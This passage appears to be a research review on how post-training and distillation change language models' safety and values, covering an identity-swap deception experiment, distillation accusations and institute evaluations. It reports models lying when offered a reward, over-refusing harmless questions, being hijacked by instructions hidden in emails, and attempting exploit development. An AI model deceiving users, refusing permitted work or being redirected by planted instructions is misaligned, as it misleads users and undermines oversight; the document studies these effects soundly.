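The effect differed between starting models, which the average doesn't show. Safety fell most in a base model, which had little safety behaviour to lose. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model also became noticeably less safe on this set, by more than the margin of error, though it changed little on the other four. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks still reduced safety much less than imitating written reasoning did, but it didn't leave every model unchanged.

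Rewarding a model for correct answers can also make it more likely to call true statements false. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study in which Cheng and colleagues rewarded a model for correct true-or-false verdicts to reduce sycophancy. Afterwards, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

Training a model for a measurable quality can also fail to produce the quality the developer wants. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model as "decisive but pliable" after it was trained on moral arguments with its own judgements as the reward. The paper distinguishes between a verdict that stays the same when the options swap places and one that doesn't shift to match the user's assumptions. A model could score well on a benchmark for the first kind of stability and still lack the second.

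### Coding data and compassion

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, found that coding data did less damage to a model's values than ordinary assistant data. The reverse would be expected if task training weakened values in general. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on documents about compassion for animals. They then used SFT to train one copy on up to 5,000 coding examples and another on the same number of general helpfulness examples, with matching settings.

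On 30 English questions about animal welfare, the starting model scored 60.2%. The copy trained on coding scored 65.2%, which wasn't a significant change, and the copy trained for helpfulness scored 35.7%. The ranking was the same in other languages, although all the later training was in English. One possible explanation is that coding uses parts of the model that overlap less with those it uses for moral reasoning.

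Reinforcement learning gave the same ranking but lower scores, 30.3% after coding training and 15.4% after helpfulness training. These scores are averages over 114 questions in several languages. The starting model's separate results imply a score of about 44% on the same questions, so coding training seems to have weakened compassion in this experiment, though less than helpfulness training did.

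The reinforcement-learning comparison also used a different reward model for each subject. Neither run checked whether the code worked, so the comparison doesn't directly test checkable rewards. Still, data that looks more like a coding benchmark did less harm to this value than data meant to make a model helpful.

### Learning to reason from another model

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, which may include reasoning as well as answers. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared open reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. They grouped the reasoning models by training method and averaged results within each group. All figures below are for neutral system prompts.

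| Measure | Instruction-tuned | SFT on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

The same training can weaken one behaviour and strengthen another. All three groups did worse on at least two of these measures, but distilled models were better at protecting private data. When the prompt included examples of refusing to disclose it, they leaked it 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for instruction-tuned models.

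Some of these changes look more like malfunctions than weaker values. The SFT group also refused about three-quarters of ordinary news questions and answered almost none correctly.

Kini and colleagues' results for reinforcement learning seem to contradict those of Cho and colleagues, but they don't come from a true before-and-after test. Kini and colleagues compared DeepScaleR, one of the models trained with reinforcement learning, with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but DeepScaleR started as a distilled DeepSeek model. Its figures therefore combine the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point, so their study is better evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

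Kini and colleagues also found that models with a larger KL divergence from the instruction-tuned version tended to have worse results. For a model that writes out its reasoning before answering,

total KL = KL of the reasoning + average KL of the answer given that reasoning

A long chain of reasoning can make the total KL divergence large even if the answers hardly change. At 0.1 per token, the total is 10 over 100 tokens and 300 over 3,000. The totals in the study ranged from 8 to 474, so differences in length could account for much of the variation. The KL divergence of the final answers would be a more useful measure of changed values.

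### What students inherit

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on ordinary, harmless instructions made student models from several families better at their tasks but more willing to comply with harmful requests. The choice of prompt template made the problem worse. The study didn't test mathematics or code.

A model trained on a safe teacher's answers can still become less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that distilling from OpenAI's o1-mini made students less safe, even though o1-mini gave in to only 3.1% of jailbreaks. A refusal doesn't show the student everything that led the teacher to refuse. Including the teacher's safety reasoning may help, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026)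 found that students trained this way still weren't as safe as their teachers, and that larger or more capable teachers didn't always produce safer students.

Training on another model's answers can also strengthen refusals when the answers are chosen for that purpose. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a distilled DeepSeek model gained 25.3% on safety after training on safety data from Qwen3-8B, a model from another company, although its reasoning got worse. We therefore can't infer much from distillation alone about how well the data taught a value.

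### Who copied whom?

Outsiders have mostly inferred distillation between companies from indirect evidence. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It did not accuse Z.ai. In July, a senior US official said that Moonshot had covertly copied Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3 (AFP, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Anthropic has account records relevant to these claims, but it also competes with the companies accused.

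Users also noticed that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 sometimes introduced themselves as Claude. A wrong name is weak evidence of distillation, because many kinds of models make this mistake. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* tested 190 models with questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes called itself ChatGPT or DeepSeek when asked in Chinese.

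A wrong name is better evidence about a model's training data when the model gives it consistently. When earlier Kimi models got their own name wrong, they called themselves Claude about 95–100% of the time. This suggests their training data contained a lot of text linking the assistant to Claude, but that text could have come from the public web as well as from deliberate distillation.

### Seven models under other names

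In July 2026, researchers used the Personascope tests in an identity-swap experiment. They added one line to the system prompt, such as "You are Claude", and checked whether the model's behaviour changed along with its name. They tested three Chinese models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3 235B) and four Western ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B).

Five scenarios openly offered a reward for lying. In one, a hiring manager asked the model whether it had finished summarising a 50-page document it had never received, and said only candidates who answered yes would get the job. The table shows how often GLM gave an answer that GPT-4.1 judged deceptive.

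| GLM 5.2's system prompt | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| None | 63–69% |
| Only the date | 43% |
| Any assistant identity | 20–40% |
| "You are Claude" | 22% |

Adding a line with the date removed a large part of the deception, even though the line had nothing to do with honesty. Naming Claude worked no better than naming ChatGPT, GLM itself or a generic helpful assistant. Under the persona selection model, GLM may play the assistant character only weakly without a system prompt, and any hint that it is in normal use makes it play that character more strongly.

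GLM's political answers also changed with the identity it was given. The researchers asked about six subjects that China censors, such as Tiananmen and Tibet. GLM gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time when told it was Claude. When told its developer was Western, it gave uncensored answers 62–81% of the time, compared with 27% when told its developer was in Beijing. GLM therefore seemed to adjust its answers to the country it was told it came from. It might have been adopting a thin persona, or it might have learned a rule about which answers are acceptable in which country.

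When told it was Claude, GLM also adopted some of Claude's manner. In the deception scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" 88% of the time. GLM used such phrases 12% of the time by default and 42% when told it was Claude. But it also said "I appreciate" in 61% of answers, compared with 1% for Sonnet, so it was partly imitating a stereotype of Claude.

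Kimi K3, by contrast, gave deceptive answers 1% of the time with no system prompt, 0% as itself and 1% as Claude, and its style hardly changed. GPT-5.2 also scored near zero, so this honesty wasn't distinctive of Claude. The political test could show little about Kimi's own values because Moonshot's service blocked 40 of 48 requests before they reached the model.

The other models' behavior doesn't consistently follow their country of origin. Llama, from Meta, gave deceptive answers 74% of the time without a system prompt and 87% when told it was Claude. Gemma, from Google, went from 87% to 97%. Both were more deceptive than GLM by default, and the same cue made them slightly more so. On political questions, Qwen never gave an uncensored answer under any identity, so its position was firmer than GLM's, even if many users would disagree with it.

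### Why GLM and Kimi don't fit a simple rule

GLM fits the thin-persona hypothesis well, but Kimi does not. Kimi was among the steadiest models in the experiment, and if training on Claude's answers always left a model easy to sway, it should have changed with its prompt as GLM did.

The strength of this counterexample depends on facts that outsiders don't have:

- If Kimi trained heavily on Claude's answers, it shows that such training doesn't always leave a thin persona, whatever happened with GLM.
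- If Kimi did not, and GLM did, the two models would fit the hypothesis.
- If neither did, they say nothing about distillation.

Even in the first case, Kimi would only show that distillation doesn't always weaken values. Distillation could still weaken them on average, and Moonshot may have made up for it through other training. Kimi and GLM also differ in pretraining, size and everything else their developers did. Users can't turn off Kimi's reasoning on Moonshot's service, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because GLM was still highly deceptive with reasoning on.

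The deception test is narrow. The stakes were fictional, each conversation lasted one turn, and the prompt stated the reward for lying, so a model could have treated the exchange as a game. Llama and Gemma may have become more deceptive because the assigned name made the exchange seem even more like role-play. The 120 trials per condition also came from only five scenarios. In the scenario with the clearest lie, GLM's deception rate fell from 88% to zero under any assistant identity, so a different choice of scenarios could have changed the overall figures considerably.

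On 17 July, Kimi called itself Claude in four of ten answers to a direct question about its identity. Three days later it always called itself Kimi, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. The results of an identity test on a hosted model may therefore reflect a recent fix as well as the original training.

### Evaluations by public institutes

Public institutes have tested both models under more demanding conditions, and the results complicate the comparison further. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent. None of the 31 public attacks succeeded. GLM also withstood more rounds of tailored attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

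GLM gave deceptive answers in most trials without a system prompt, but it was hard to hijack. It also refused most of the openly malicious requests about computer security, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten agent tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did. Its refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious.

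Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. It almost never lied to a pretend hiring manager, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on a simulated company network.

In its comparisons between countries, CAISI tested the US models with their companies' external safeguards switched on, including classifiers that block some requests. It tested GLM without additional safeguards, as people would use it if they ran the weights on their own computers. This is a reasonable comparison of what users can get, but the difference in refusals partly reflects software outside the models, so it doesn't show that the US models' values are more robust.

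### The missing experiment

No study isolates the effect of benchmark targeting on values. To do so, researchers could give copies of one base model the same amount of post-training, including the same examples about values. One copy would train mostly on the formats and subjects of popular benchmarks, and another on equally difficult but more varied tasks. Researchers would then compare the copies' values under the same cues, long conversations and attacks. A similar experiment could vary whether the training answers came from the model itself or from another assistant.

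The closest evidence on models trained for benchmarks comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, who compared models trained with equal compute, with and without data on beneficial traits. Their results suggest that a model's values can end up less robust when training doesn't address them, but the control model trained on OpenAI's usual data, which wasn't designed to target benchmarks.

It would help if developers of released models disclosed the kind of information the Allen Institute provides for Olmo 3. CAISI noted that Z.ai hadn't reported any results on safeguards or agent security for GLM-5.2. Without knowing how much of the training covered these, outsiders can't tell whether GLM's sensitivity to its system prompt comes from too little character training, from training for benchmarks, or from a decision to make the model follow its prompt closely.
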